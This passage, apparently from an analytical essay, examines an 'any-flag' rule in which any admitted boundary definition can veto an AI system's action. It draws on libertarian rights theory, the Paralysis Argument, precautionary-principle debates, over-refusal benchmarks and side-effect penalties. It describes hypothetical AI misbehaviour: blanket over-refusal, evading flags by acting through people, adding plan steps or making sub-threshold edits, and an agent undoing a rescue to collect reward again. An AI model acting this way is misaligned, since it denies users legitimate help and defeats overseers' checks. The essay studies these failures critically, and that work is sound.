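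Beltoft and colleagues tested their procedure in a simulation of 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them model developers and half citizens drawn at random. In each of 100 rounds, the citizens made about 20 proposals and also filed claims that existing provisions were contested. The committee could process a combined total of 20 proposals and claims per round. Honest members recognized a harmful proposal 85% of the time. A run counted as a success if at least 90% of the provisions that entered the constitution were harmless.

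When dishonest citizens tried to insert harmful provisions, at least 95% of runs succeeded as long as no more than 55% of citizens were dishonest. When they instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, the limit was 80%. Flooding did harm by causing delays. It left an average of 2,737 items waiting at the end of a run, across all levels of dishonesty, compared with 444 under the other attack. Even with no dishonest citizens, the average backlog was 465.

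Flooding would harm an any-flag system more than the simulated one. In the simulation, a false claim that gets through only attaches an unnecessary minority version to a provision, whereas in an any-flag system, a false carving that gets through blocks actions until somebody removes it. Meanwhile, a genuine carving may be stuck in the queue and not yet protecting anyone.

Giving developers more seats made the simulated committee much more robust. When at least three-quarters of citizens were dishonest, the median share of harmless provisions was zero if developers held a quarter of the seats, 58% if they held half, and 100% if they held three-quarters. But the simulation assumes that every developer is honest, so it measures only how much an incorruptible bloc helps. The company with a fee for each prevented admission is a reason to doubt that developers would be incorruptible.

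### The regress of plausibility

Suppose a project avoids these problems and agrees that a carving is plausible only if at least six independent experts support it. Requiring five would also be reasonable. The any-flag rule is based on the idea that when several definitions are reasonable, each should be able to stop an action. "Plausible" also has several reasonable definitions, so a consistent designer would admit any carving that meets at least one of them.

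People who accept five experts will find it hard to call four unreasonable, and the same goes for three. Let S₀ contain only the six-expert standard, and let each later set contain the standards before it plus any that their supporters would call reasonable. If Bₙ is the set of carvings that pass at least one standard in Sₙ, then

B₀ ⊆ B₁ ⊆ B₂ ⊆ …

and the permitted set can only shrink at each step. Pascal's single serious theologian is near the end of this slope, and the young author whom nobody has condemned is a little further down. A number such as α gives no firmer footing. If 0.0005 is a reasonable threshold, 0.0004 is hardly unreasonable, and as the threshold approaches zero every hypothesis gets in.

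Philosophers call the underlying problem higher-order vagueness. The borderline cases of "bald" have no clear starting point, so "borderline" is vague too. In Fine's notation, where D means "definitely", D(it does not cross) can be indefinite. A cautious system might then require DD(it does not cross), meaning that the action definitely counts as definitely not crossing. But DD(it does not cross) can be indefinite too, and so on. Each added D can make the requirement stricter, and in the worst case hardly any useful action meets every requirement in the series.

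Timothy Williamson rejects the picture behind this regress in *Vagueness* (1994). He argues that a vague word has a sharp limit but that we cannot know where it lies. On his view, there is an exact number of experts at which a carving becomes plausible. If that number is five, a person who guesses five is right only by luck, because she would still have guessed five if people had used the word slightly differently and the limit had been six. Knowledge requires a margin for error, which nobody has so close to the limit. Higher-order vagueness then becomes a limit on self-knowledge, since a person may know that a carving is plausible without being able to know that she knows it.

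If Williamson is right, there is exactly one set of plausible definitions, but we can't always know whether a borderline definition belongs to it. Refusing an action that a borderline definition forbids guards against the possibility that the definition is in fact plausible. Many philosophers find it incredible that loose everyday usage could fix the limits of the set so precisely. Williamson's view also doesn't tell a designer what to build. To be safe, she could admit every definition that she doesn't know to be implausible, but in borderline cases she can't always tell whether she knows that a definition is implausible.

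### What could stop it

A dated register would stop the regress inside the machine, because a system that consults the register never needs to interpret "plausible". "The carvings on the register on 1 January" is very precise. People would still disagree about what belongs on the register, but they would vote by a deadline, and the result would stand until the next revision even if it was mistaken, as a highest court's judgement does.

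The people who vote also don't have to use the any-flag rule themselves. The guarantee depends on which carvings the ensemble contains, not on how they got in. Suppose a panel has twelve members who judge independently, and each votes for a sound carving 70% of the time and for a foolish one 20% of the time:

| Votes needed for admission | Sound carvings rejected | Foolish carvings admitted |
|---|---|---|
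| 1 of 12 | almost none | 93% |
| 4 of 12 | 0.2% | 21% |
| 7 of 12 | 12% | 0.4% |

If one panel member's vote is enough to admit a definition, nearly every definition will be admitted, which repeats the problem of letting any one definition forbid an action. A simple majority keeps out almost all the foolish definitions but also rejects about one sound definition in eight. Requiring four votes seems a fair compromise if a missed violation is much worse than a needless refusal. The invented percentages matter less than the members' independence, because if none of them has ever depended on a phone as Ana does, all twelve may misjudge her definition.

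Somebody still has to appoint the panel and pick the number four. Beltoft and colleagues, following the political theorist Jon Elster, accept that every founding of a constitution has this gap, because the authority that would make the founding legitimate can't exist before it. Designers therefore can't derive the stopping point from the any-flag rule, however cautious they are. They can only choose it openly and allow appeals.

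The register needs a separate rule for removing carvings. Removing one can expose somebody to a harm that no other carving on the register covers, which is a reason to make removal harder than admission. But if carvings are easy to add and hard to remove, the register grows with every revision and the set of permitted actions keeps shrinking. The committee in *Living constitutions* reviews each contested provision on a fixed schedule and returns it to settled status once the disagreement has ended. The register could work the same way, as long as Ana, or somebody acting for her, gets notice before the phone carving is reviewed.

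## How the rule comes to forbid ordinary conduct

Even with a fixed list of boundary definitions, the rule can still leave the system unable to do anything useful. A single definition that counts every crossing as a violation, however slight, is enough to forbid nearly all contact between people. Every action flagged under that definition does violate it, so these flags differ from the false alarms that accumulate across many fallible definitions.

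It is easy to accidentally define a boundary so that ordinary conduct violates it. Every real boundary leaks a little, so whoever defines one has to choose how much leakage to tolerate. If they tolerate none, Ana's neighbour violates her boundary by breathing out near her window.

### Photons, exhaust fumes and a pin

Libertarian philosophers have argued about this problem for decades. Many of them hold that people own their bodies and possessions, and that nobody may cross the boundaries of either without the owner's consent. Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that in the tradition he followed, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* (Sobel, 2012) explains that this strictness is appealing because it lets a libertarian object to taking someone's kidney for a stranger without first weighing the owner's loss against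 the stranger's gain. The any-flag rule has the same appeal, since nobody has to weigh a flag against the benefits.

In *Problems*, the economist David Friedman (1995), himself a libertarian, shows that treating property rights as absolute would forbid ordinary conduct. If he fires a thousand-megawatt laser at your front door, he plainly violates your property rights. But if those rights are absolute, the strength of the beam shouldn't matter, so he also violates them when he switches on a lamp that you can see from your land. Carbon dioxide is a pollutant, so he would also need his neighbours' permission to exhale.

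Sobel's example is a pollutant from cars, lawnmowers and toaster factories whose only effect is to make people itch once a year. If the size of a harm makes no difference to the strength of the right, each itch takes as much social good to justify as the removal of a kidney. So many people would itch that most industry and transport would have to stop. Nozick resisted a similar conclusion about risky acts, saying it would "ill fit a picture of a free society".

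Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, adds that such theories can also be too permissive. They forbid harmless traces of pollution, but may provide little basis for objecting to imposing a serious risk on someone if the damage never happens. A definition of a boundary that counts only actual contact as a violation would have the same two faults.

The rule can forbid ordinary conduct even if its designers aren't libertarians. *Trivial Rights Infringements* argues that the problem isn't peculiar to libertarianism, using the example of somebody who backs out of a driveway and sends a few particles of exhaust into a neighbour's lungs.

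The any-flag rule is stricter than Nozick's view, which left open whether rights give way when the alternative is a moral catastrophe. Friedman imagines a madman about to fire on a crowd. The only rifle that could stop him belongs to a man who has publicly refused to lend it, even to save hundreds of lives. Friedman concludes that he would very much hope somebody took the rifle. A definition of the boundary that includes possessions would count taking it as a violation, so the rule forbids taking it even to save the crowd.

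### Consent, payment, size and harm

One way to permit ordinary conduct under the rule is to say that people have already consented to it. On this view, I implicitly allow you to turn on your lights by turning on mine. Friedman objects that a defender of taxes can argue just as plausibly that everyone consents to them by using public services. Charles Fried proposed a bargain in which each person accepts trivial risks from others in return for permission to impose such risks on them. According to Sobel, Railton answered that people impose very unequal risks on one another.

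Zwolinski (2014), in *Libertarianism and Pollution*, finds that Nozick, Rothbard and Eric Mack all aim at a related principle, "live and let live", but that none of their arguments for it entirely succeeds. His post *A New Essay on Libertarianism and Pollution* credits the phrase to Baron Bramwell, a judge in an English case of 1862. The principle suits neighbours who put up with similar nuisances from each other, but it suits Ana and her AI system less well, because the system can affect her all day through her devices while she imposes almost nothing on it.

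Payment is more promising. On Sobel's reading, Nozick lets people cross a boundary without consent if they pay the owner enough to leave her no worse off by her own judgement. Trivial crossings then become cheap, and serious ones may cost more than anybody can pay. But Sobel imagines someone like the late Howard Hughes, very rich and terrified of contamination, who would accept no sum for a speck of pollution and so could still stop the traffic. Some people also can't be reached to be paid, as distant neighbours couldn't be when people first used fire. And although each of a billion people might accept payment for a one-in-a-billion risk of death, no payment could compensate the person who died.

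Payment raises a further difficulty for an AI system. Sobel notes that a desperately poor person would often need less compensation than a rich one, so her boundary would be cheaper to cross. The company that earns a fee for each hospital admission it prevents could set a price for deleting Ana's appointments and treat the payment as a business expense.

Designers could ignore crossings below a minimum size. Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka, who defend a left-wing form of self-ownership, take this possibility seriously and concede that, on the strictest version of their view, a firefighter violates your rights if a chip of stone flies a hundred yards and lightly flicks your hand. Friedman asks who decides what is significant. If the owner decides, nothing has changed, and if somebody else does, the right depends on that person's view of the consequences. Sobel adds that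 small crossings by different people can add up to a large one, although no single person has done anything wrong. One system could do the same by altering a word a day in the notes on Ana's phone, staying below the limit each time, until they no longer recorded what she had decided.

Sobel prefers protection that grows with the harm. On his illustrative figures, a crossing that does N units of harm is permissible only if it produces at least 20N units of good, so you may take his tennis racket to save a life but not his kidney. According to the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, the philosopher Mulkeen objects that proposals of this kind make rights less important than social utility, which is what believers in rights wanted to avoid. In any case, Sobel's proposal is incompatible with the any-flag rule, under which one flag is enough to forbid an action.

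Another possibility is to protect people from harm rather than from contact. The economist Murray Rothbard took this approach in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*. Radio waves cross everybody's land, but he didn't count them as an invasion because, in his view, an invasion has to interfere with the owner's use or enjoyment of the property. FEE, an American free-market foundation, defends him by citing his use of the legal distinction between trespass and nuisance. *At Some Point It Would Be Nice If Rothbard's Critics Actually Read* quotes a sharp reply from Gene Callahan, who asked what had become of the doctrine that value is subjective. If a neighbour insists that radio waves ruin his enjoyment of his garden, Rothbard has no obvious basis for correcting him.

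Protecting people only from harm also removes one attraction of the boundary approach, which is that it doesn't require a list of what the victim values. Such a list is needed to determine whether a crossing spoils a person's use or enjoyment of something.

Michael Huemer's answer is probably the most practical. In a passage that Econlib (2014) reproduces, he argues that some broad features of property are natural, but that conventions or laws have to settle the details, including the difference between a laser and a lamp. Sobel points out that a libertarian can't rely too heavily on convention, since the same conventions permit redistributive taxes. A designer doesn't have this problem and could copy the local law of nuisance.

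The trouble is that the any-flag rule always follows the strictest carving. Suppose the carvings all measure leakage L(a) in the same way but tolerate different amounts, so that carving b flags an action when L(a) is greater than t_b. The rule then permits an action only if

L(a) ≤ the smallest t_b in B.

If nineteen definitions of a boundary adopt the tolerance found in nuisance law and a twentieth has none, the rule still forbids everything the twentieth counts as a violation. A sensible tolerance helps only if every definition admitted to the register must include one.

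### The Paralysis Argument

Tiny crossings aren't the only route to paralysis. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, count only serious harms, and still conclude that a person who takes common constraints on harming seriously should do as little as possible. They argue in steps:

1. Everyday acts change who is born. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a difference of milliseconds can decide which sperm fertilizes the egg. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act which alters the timing of 700,000 days, counted across everyone it touches, has probably changed a conception.
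2. The new people go on to harm some people and help others. An American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal, which gives each driver roughly a 1% chance of being in a fatal one. Over the centuries the trip causes many deaths and prevents many others.
3. The driver has no reason to expect more deaths than rescues, or the reverse.
4. The reason against causing a harm is stronger than the reason for conferring an equal benefit. This is why most people think it wrong to drive over one person on the way to rescuing five.
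5. Causing a harm is also worse than allowing it, whereas conferring a benefit is no better than allowing it. If a vial of medicine could save one person in your hands or five in somebody else's, you should let the other person have it.

In simplified form, suppose the trip causes n deaths and prevents n, and that a death you cause counts k times as much as a life you save, with k greater than 1. The trip then scores

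n − kn = −(k − 1)n.

If the driver stays at home, just as many people may die or survive in ways she can't foresee, but she only allows these outcomes, so the deaths and survivals cancel and the score is zero. The groceries can't make up the difference, because n keeps growing for as long as civilization lasts. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the trip to rolling enchanted dice for a one-dollar prize, where the roll is about equally likely to save a life or kill somebody.

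MacAskill and Mogensen think the conclusion that we should sit still is absurd, and that it counts against the combination of principles in steps 4 and 5. In a published response, *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) takes the constraint to mean that, other things being equal, the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing it. A large enough benefit can still outweigh such a constraint. No benefit can outweigh the any-flag rule, so it is more vulnerable to the argument than the theories MacAskill and Mogensen attack. A definition that flags any action expected to lead eventually to somebody's violent death would flag every trip to the supermarket.

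### Which escapes are open to a machine

Several objections to the argument suggest ways to draw the boundary more narrowly. James Lenman holds that people should ordinarily disregard effects that even a conscientious person couldn't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no single probability can separate foreseeable effects from unforeseeable ones, since a chance small enough to ignore when one life is at stake may be far too large when a million are. This limit is harder to maintain for a machine, because a better world model lets it foresee more of the distant effects of its actions. On this approach, a more capable system would have fewer permitted actions.

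A person can also do harm through somebody else's free choice. MacAskill and Mogensen give the example of an arms trader who sells weapons to a dictator and knows what he will do with them. Designers have a further reason to reject an exemption for such harm, because it would encourage an AI system to act through people. The system could persuade Ana's brother to delete her appointments and leave the responsibility with him.

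Exempting long, complicated causal chains would be just as risky. MacAskill and Mogensen describe a stage magician's box with a button on it and millions of unknown mechanisms inside. If you press the button knowing that a member of the audience will die as a result, you have killed her, even if you barely understand how the box works. If a system could avoid being flagged by adding steps to a plan, it would have good reason to add them.

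A more useful objection is that the trip makes no particular person worse off in expectation. Anyone it might harm is equally likely to benefit, so the driver could justify it to each person in advance. How designers phrase a carving therefore affects whether it forbids the trip. For an ordinary shopping trip, the answer to "Will this lead to somebody's injury?" is yes, but the answer to "Does this raise Ana's risk of injury?" is no. A separate carving for each protected person would avoid this form of paralysis, even if the register covered the whole population.

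MacAskill and Mogensen resist the objection with a case from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose onboard AI will prevent it from braking for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to more deaths among the patients inside. The ambulance would make every resident safer in expectation, but MacAskill and Mogensen think the town may not use it. If they are right, a definition of the boundary that looks only at each person's risk in advance would permit something seriously wrong. But a definition could also count running somebody down as a violation, since by then the victim is a particular person in plain view. Together, the two tests would permit the shopping trip and still forbid the ambulance from hitting the pedestrian.

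Philosophers have also tried to limit the number of possible victims. On a common account, an act harms someone only if she would otherwise have been better off, so an act can't harm people who wouldn't have existed without it. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that, probably for hundreds or thousands of years, those people will go on affecting others who would have existed anyway.

Mogensen and MacAskill's preferred answer is to live for the long-term future. Working to prevent human extinction has possible benefits on the same enormous scale as the unforeseen harms, so weighing the two no longer favours doing nothing. *The paralysis argument* (2021), the journal version of their paper, keeps this answer and acknowledges how demanding it is. The answer doesn't work under the any-flag rule, which gives no credit for benefits of any size.

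### When asking permission is already a crossing

Consent would remove many of these flags, but to get it the system has to send a message, and a message changes the person who receives it. Reading "May I move your appointment?" leaves a new memory in Ana's brain, so a carving that flags any change the system makes inside her boundary will flag the question. It would also flag a message asking whether she minds receiving questions, or one explaining why the system had refused to act.

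Critch's definition avoids this for ordinary speech, because a sentence that reaches Ana through her eyes or ears doesn't count as infiltration. When a commenter asked davidad about sound, he also thought that ordinary speech doesn't pierce a boundary, though a noise loud enough to cause damage does. He saw no fundamental difference between sound and touch.

The phone carving is harder to repair because a text message changes the phone before Ana perceives anything. A designer could treat the phone's radio receiver as one of Ana's senses, so that the text would arrive through perception. But a remote command to delete her hospital appointment uses the same receiver, so it would arrive through perception too. To separate the two, the designer would have to specify what each kind of signal normally does to a phone. A text message, for example, normally adds to the inbox but leaves the calendar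 alone.

A reader of davidad's answers raised the same difficulty about living cells. Many viruses don't tear a cell's membrane. The cell lets them in, as it does nutrients. The reader couldn't see why only the virus would count as a violation, unless the definition mentions what the cell prefers. For people, davidad's test was whether they keep their usual control over accepting what somebody offers. That test works for food on a plate but is less clear for a sentence, since nobody can decide whether to understand a sentence before hearing it.

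Messages can also be dangerous, because a very capable system might use them to manipulate people. davidad's boundary definition didn't fully cover psychological harm, and he suggested that designers might forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Less capable AI supervisors would reject any action they could interpret as a meaningful message. Another participant thought this was probably no longer an option, given how companies and states already use such systems. A total ban would prevent persuasion, but it would also stop the system from asking Ana anything.

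Ana's standing consent to messages is the simplest remedy for her, but it doesn't cover people who never signed up, such as a doctor's receptionist whom the system needs to ring. Designers could exempt all ordinary messages to such people, but that would also exempt the note telling Ana's friend that she no longer needs lifts. The exemption would have to depend on what the message says and whether Ana approved it, which involves much more than checking whether an action crossed a boundary.

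### What refusals by language models show

Researchers have measured a milder form of this problem in chatbots. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. They added 200 contrasting questions that a model should refuse. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions when it ran with Meta's original safety instructions, and less than half as many without them.

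For OR-Bench, released in 2024, Justin Cui and colleagues used language models to produce about 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but aren't, and 600 that are. Across the models they tested, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

Both tests are old for this field, so their rates shouldn't be read as estimates for current models. The comparison with boundaries is also loose, because a chatbot usually makes one overall judgement about a user's request, whereas an any-flag system applies many definitions to actions that may affect people who made no request.

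The design of XSTest would still be useful, because a system that refuses everything gets a perfect score if testers count only the violations it prevents. For Ana's system, testers could pair each violation with a similar-looking harmless act. One pair could be deleting a hospital appointment and deleting a duplicate entry at Ana's request. Another could be hiding her car keys and handing them to her when she asks. If a carving flags both acts in most pairs, it is detecting contact with the phone or the keys, and its author should revise it before it goes into the register.

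## When doing nothing also crosses a boundary

If a definition is so strict that it forbids ordinary conduct, designers can revise it or keep it off the register. The problem is harder when every definition on the register is sensible and the system still violates one of them whatever it does. Critics have said for decades that precautionary rules have this problem, and they usually call such rules incoherent.

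### The objection in four premises

Suppose Ana is asleep, her home has a gas leak, and the AI system has only two options. It can send in an uninvited repairer or it can wait. The objection to the any-flag rule then has four premises:

1. The rule judges every option the system has.
2. Omissions are options, and an omission can cross a boundary.
3. In some situations, at least one admitted carving flags each option.
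4. A usable rule must permit at least one option.

Entering Ana's home is a violation under the definition that protects her home. If omissions count, waiting is also a violation under the definition that protects her body. The rule then permits nothing, so it is unusable in the kind of emergency where Ana most needs help.

One carving can forbid both options by itself, but the conflict can also arise between carvings that each work perfectly well alone. Suppose carving 1 protects Ana's body and counts omissions, while carving 2 protects her home and counts only acts. Then

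P({1}) = {enter}, P({2}) = {wait}, P({1, 2}) = ∅.

If one definition of a boundary forbids acting and another forbids doing nothing, each is clear, but no system can follow both. Adding a definition can only shrink the set of permitted options, so a longer list of definitions will tend to produce more of these conflicts.

The rule can forbid both entering and waiting without contradicting itself, so "incoherent" is a slightly misleading word here. But one of the two will happen anyway. A machine that refuses both options waits by default while the gas spreads, so the flag against waiting has no effect.

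Whether waiting can cross a boundary depends on what the definition measures. Critch's infiltration covers any influence that reaches the inside without going through perception, regardless of who started it, so gas in Ana's lungs counts the same whether the system opened the tap or ignored the alarm. davidad's night-watchman would also lose points for a leak it failed to stop, because its score depends on how intact each citizen's boundary remains. But an instruction not to cross boundaries seems to concern only what the system itself does.

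### Precaution on every side

The precautionary principle in environmental law has faced the same objection. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) calls its weak versions sensible. They hold that regulators needn't wait for scientific certainty before acting against a serious threat. He criticizes a strong version, which requires regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The risk only has to meet a low standard of scientific plausibility. The any-flag rule is similar, but it is triggered by a plausible definition of a boundary instead of a plausible risk.

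Sunstein complains that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all" because regulation creates risks too. Long tests before a drug goes on sale protect patients from bad drugs but deprive others of good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. In 2001 the American government considered lowering the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. On the worst estimate, the old limit caused more than 100 deaths a year. The new one would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also feared that the expense would close local water companies and that people would then dig private wells, whose water could contain even more arsenic. Because both limits carry risks, the strong principle forbids both.

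Sunstein explains the principle's appeal partly by what people overlook. They feel a loss more keenly than a missed benefit, tend to assume that nature is benign, and neglect the wider effects of regulation. Because they overlook those effects, the principle seems to offer clear guidance. Designers could make a similar mistake when they write carvings. If they picture somebody breaking into Ana's home, they could write a definition that detects intruders, and waiting would seem harmless.

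His book *Laws of Fear* (2005) repeats the criticism but keeps a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Even this narrower principle needs a limit on what counts as possible. Neil Manson's *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) divides such principles into the damage feared, the knowledge required and the remedy. If a principle requires a remedy whenever a catastrophe is merely possible, it defeats itself, because one can always imagine the remedy causing a catastrophe.

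Manson's objection resembles a standard reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it prudent to believe in God, and the reply is that another possible god might punish that belief. Ana's register would have the same problem if it included every conceivable carving, since one of them would forbid whatever another required. If carvings had to pass a real test of plausibility, this conflict would no longer be inevitable.

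The any-flag rule faces this problem less often than the strong precautionary principle does. Nearly every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk to somebody's health, so the precautionary principle rules out almost every option. But when Ana's system decides not to reorganize her calendar, it's hard to find a sensible definition of a boundary that makes this a violation. The objection to the any-flag rule is strongest in emergencies and in tasks the system has already taken over, such as reminding Ana to take her medication.

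### Peterson's impossibility result

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, tries to turn the complaint into a theorem. He considers decisions in which some outcomes are fatal, and proves that no preference between acts can satisfy a precautionary condition together with other conditions he considers reasonable. The conditions in his more general result, as Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets them out, are roughly these:

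- **Precaution.** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, prefer the other act, provided the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
- **Dominance.** If one act turns out at least as well as another in every possible state of the world, don't prefer the other.
- **Total order.** Preferences cover every pair of acts, never run both ways, and are transitive.
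- **The Archimedean condition.** If a worse non-fatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

The likelihoods can be as rough as "very likely" and "not very likely", but numbers make the Archimedean condition easier to follow. Suppose a gamble has four equally likely results, +10, +5, −5 and −10. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 lowers the average, and moving ten points from −10 to −5 restores it. The condition requires this sort of compensation even when the worst result is death.

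Boyer-Kassem thinks this begs the question. People accept the precautionary principle because they regard some outcomes as too terrible for ordinary gains to offset. The Archimedean condition implies that ordinary gains can offset them, so it is no surprise that the two contradict each other. He also objects that Peterson's conditions require a complete list of possible outcomes, whereas many writers think precaution matters most when the list is incomplete. For example, nobody had considered damage to the ozone layer when factories began making the chemicals that caused it.

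Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that what Peterson's precautionary condition recommends can depend on how outcomes are described. The condition compares only the single most likely fatal outcome of each act. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways to repair it. To give his case some numbers, suppose that with method Y the repair team dies if one particular device explodes, which has a probability of 20%. With method X the team dies if any of six other devices explodes, each with a probability of 5%, and at most one device will explode. Method X is more dangerous, at 30% against 20%, but the condition compares 5% with 20% and recommends X. If we describe the six explosions as one event, "a device explodes", the condition compares 30% with 20% and recommends Y, even though nothing in the plant has changed.

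This resembles the weakness of the credible set, where splitting one carving into two wordings can remove both from the set. The plain any-flag rule avoids the problem because it applies each carving to the whole action. The problem returns if a carving flags an action only when a single route to harm is likely enough, so the carving's author should first add up the probabilities of all the routes.

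In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), Peterson maintained that he could answer each objection, and Boyer-Kassem defended the objections again in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* later extended the impossibility results to deep uncertainty and to values that can't be measured on one scale, the cases where defenders of the principle had hoped to escape them. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* adds further impossibility results and notes that readers can respond by giving up either the principle or the conditions that conflict with it.

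The second choice is easy for the any-flag rule. Its designers reject the Archimedean condition because they don't want any benefit, however large, to cancel a flag. The rule also violates total order, since it doesn't rank the actions it refuses. Its designers have therefore already accepted most of what Peterson's theorem shows. Ana's gas leak is a more serious problem because it requires only that the system will do one of two things, with no trade-off between death and ordinary goods and no theory of preference.

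### Two repairs for the precautionary principle

Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) denies that a precautionary rule should judge every choice. His principle is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and he applies it only under conditions adapted from John Rawls:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
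- The other options have outcomes they can hardly accept.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

If these conditions hold for the gas leak, Gardiner's principle requires the system to enter, because a stranger in the hall is better than an explosion. That comparison depends on how bad each outcome is, which the any-flag rule's verdicts of 0 or 1 don't record. The worst verdict is 1 for both entering and waiting, so applying maximin to the verdicts produces a tie.

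The restriction on scope is easier to adopt. Designers could apply the any-flag rule only when at least one option has no flags, and otherwise use a different rule, such as choosing the least bad flagged option. This avoids the objection, but it gives up the guarantee when every option is flagged. If the other rule is more permissive, the system also has an incentive to get into such situations.

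*There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether one restricted principle is enough. It disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle fits people's intuitions about the central cases, and suggests that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation work better together. Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic has more support. Hopster, who defends a version of the principle for climate policy, reports that scholars on all sides agree on it. For boundaries, this requirement is equivalent to the plausibility test for carvings, and it raises the same disputes over who applies it.

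Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), instead denies that a well-chosen version of the principle must forbid every option. He requires a precaution to be proportional, which has two parts. It must be consistent, meaning that the same version of the principle that recommends it doesn't also forbid it. And it must be efficient, so that if several precautions are consistent, one chooses the less costly. (The European Commission's guidelines, which Sunstein discusses, also ask for consistency, but there it means treating similar risks similarly.)

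Boyer-Kassem quotes a version of the principle from Steel that restricts an activity if a scientifically plausible mechanism could make it lead to a catastrophe. Waiting for gas to build up fits that description, and sending in a repairer doesn't. So this version requires the system to enter, without contradiction. If a neighbour with a key could do the repair as well as a stranger with a crowbar, sending the neighbour is more efficient.

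Steel's repair only partly works for boundaries. Designers could test the register on emergencies and revise it whenever it leaves no permitted action. They would have to do this before release, because a system that could drop any carving that got in its way would again be choosing its own definition. But consistency doesn't determine which carving to revise, since the one that protects Ana's body and the one that protects her home are each consistent alone. Somebody has to judge that an uninvited visit is less serious than breathing gas. That judgement is easy here, but the any-flag rule was supposed to work without it.

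### The reply that only acts count

A simpler answer is that a boundary rule applies only to what the system does, not to what it fails to do. Waiting is then never a violation, so the permitted set always contains it. Many people find this distinction natural. Common law generally doesn't punish a passer-by who fails to rescue a stranger from the water, though it does punish someone who pushes the stranger in.

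Philosophers disagree about how much the distinction between doing harm and allowing it matters in itself. James Rachels (1975) described two men who each stand to inherit if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in his bath. Jones comes in to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and slides under the water, and Jones watches, ready to push him back under if necessary. Rachels argued that Jones behaved no better than Smith. Defenders of the distinction reply that one pair of cases doesn't show that it never matters, and that Jones's wicked motive may hide a difference that would be visible in other cases. Whichever side is right, a rule that covers only acts would allow a machine to watch the boy drown, and the machine would have a reason to do so if his death served its task.

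An AI that automates the whole economy and then stops maintaining it is an even worse case, because the AI itself created the dependence. Ana's AI could do the same on a small scale if it took over her medication reminders, she stopped using her old alarm clock, and the reminders then stopped. If omissions don't count as violations, the AI has crossed no boundary. If stopping an established service counts as an act, the designers need a way to distinguish withdrawing a service from never having provided it.

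Law offers a partial answer, since it punishes omissions by people with a duty to act, such as parents and lifeguards. Designers could similarly list the tasks the system is responsible for and count omissions as violations only in those tasks. This would cover the reminders. But if the list included the gas alarm, the original conflict would return, because the system would have a duty to stop the leak and also be forbidden to enter.

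Inaction also isn't the same as keeping still. Jonathan Bennett imagined a man in a sealed room full of fine metallic dust. If he stays perfectly still for two minutes, the dust settles, closes an electric circuit and sets something off. Any movement would prevent this, so it seems odd to treat his stillness as letting events take their course. The problem is a practical one for software, where doing nothing might mean sending no new command, repeating the last command, or switching off. In a house full of connected devices, these could have very different results.

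### Choosing a baseline

Researchers who try to stop AI agents from causing unwanted side effects have had to define inaction precisely. Their usual method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward according to how far its conduct changes the world from some baseline. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), compare three baselines:

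- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until now and then did nothing at this step.

To measure the distance from the baseline, they use relative reachability. Let R(x; s) be a number from 0 to 1 that is higher the faster the agent could bring the world from state x to state s. The penalty is the average, over all states s, of

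max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

Breaking a vase incurs a large penalty because it makes every state with an intact vase unreachable. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, instead give the agent a set of extra goals, which may be random, and penalize an action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve them compared with doing nothing at that step. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring power.

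Under the starting-state baseline, an agent is responsible for changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small simulated worlds, sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a diner. Once he eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the sushi away before he can eat it.

The inaction baseline removes that incentive but creates another, which is to undo a rescue after being rewarded for it. In a second test, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. When Turner and colleagues penalized their agent for such departures, it rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. With the stepwise baseline, it left the vase in safety, because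 once the vase had been rescued, doing nothing would keep it intact. Ana's system might likewise close a leaking gas valve, receive credit for closing it and then open it again.

The baseline also determines whether waiting counts as a change in Ana's home. Suppose the air was clean when the system started.

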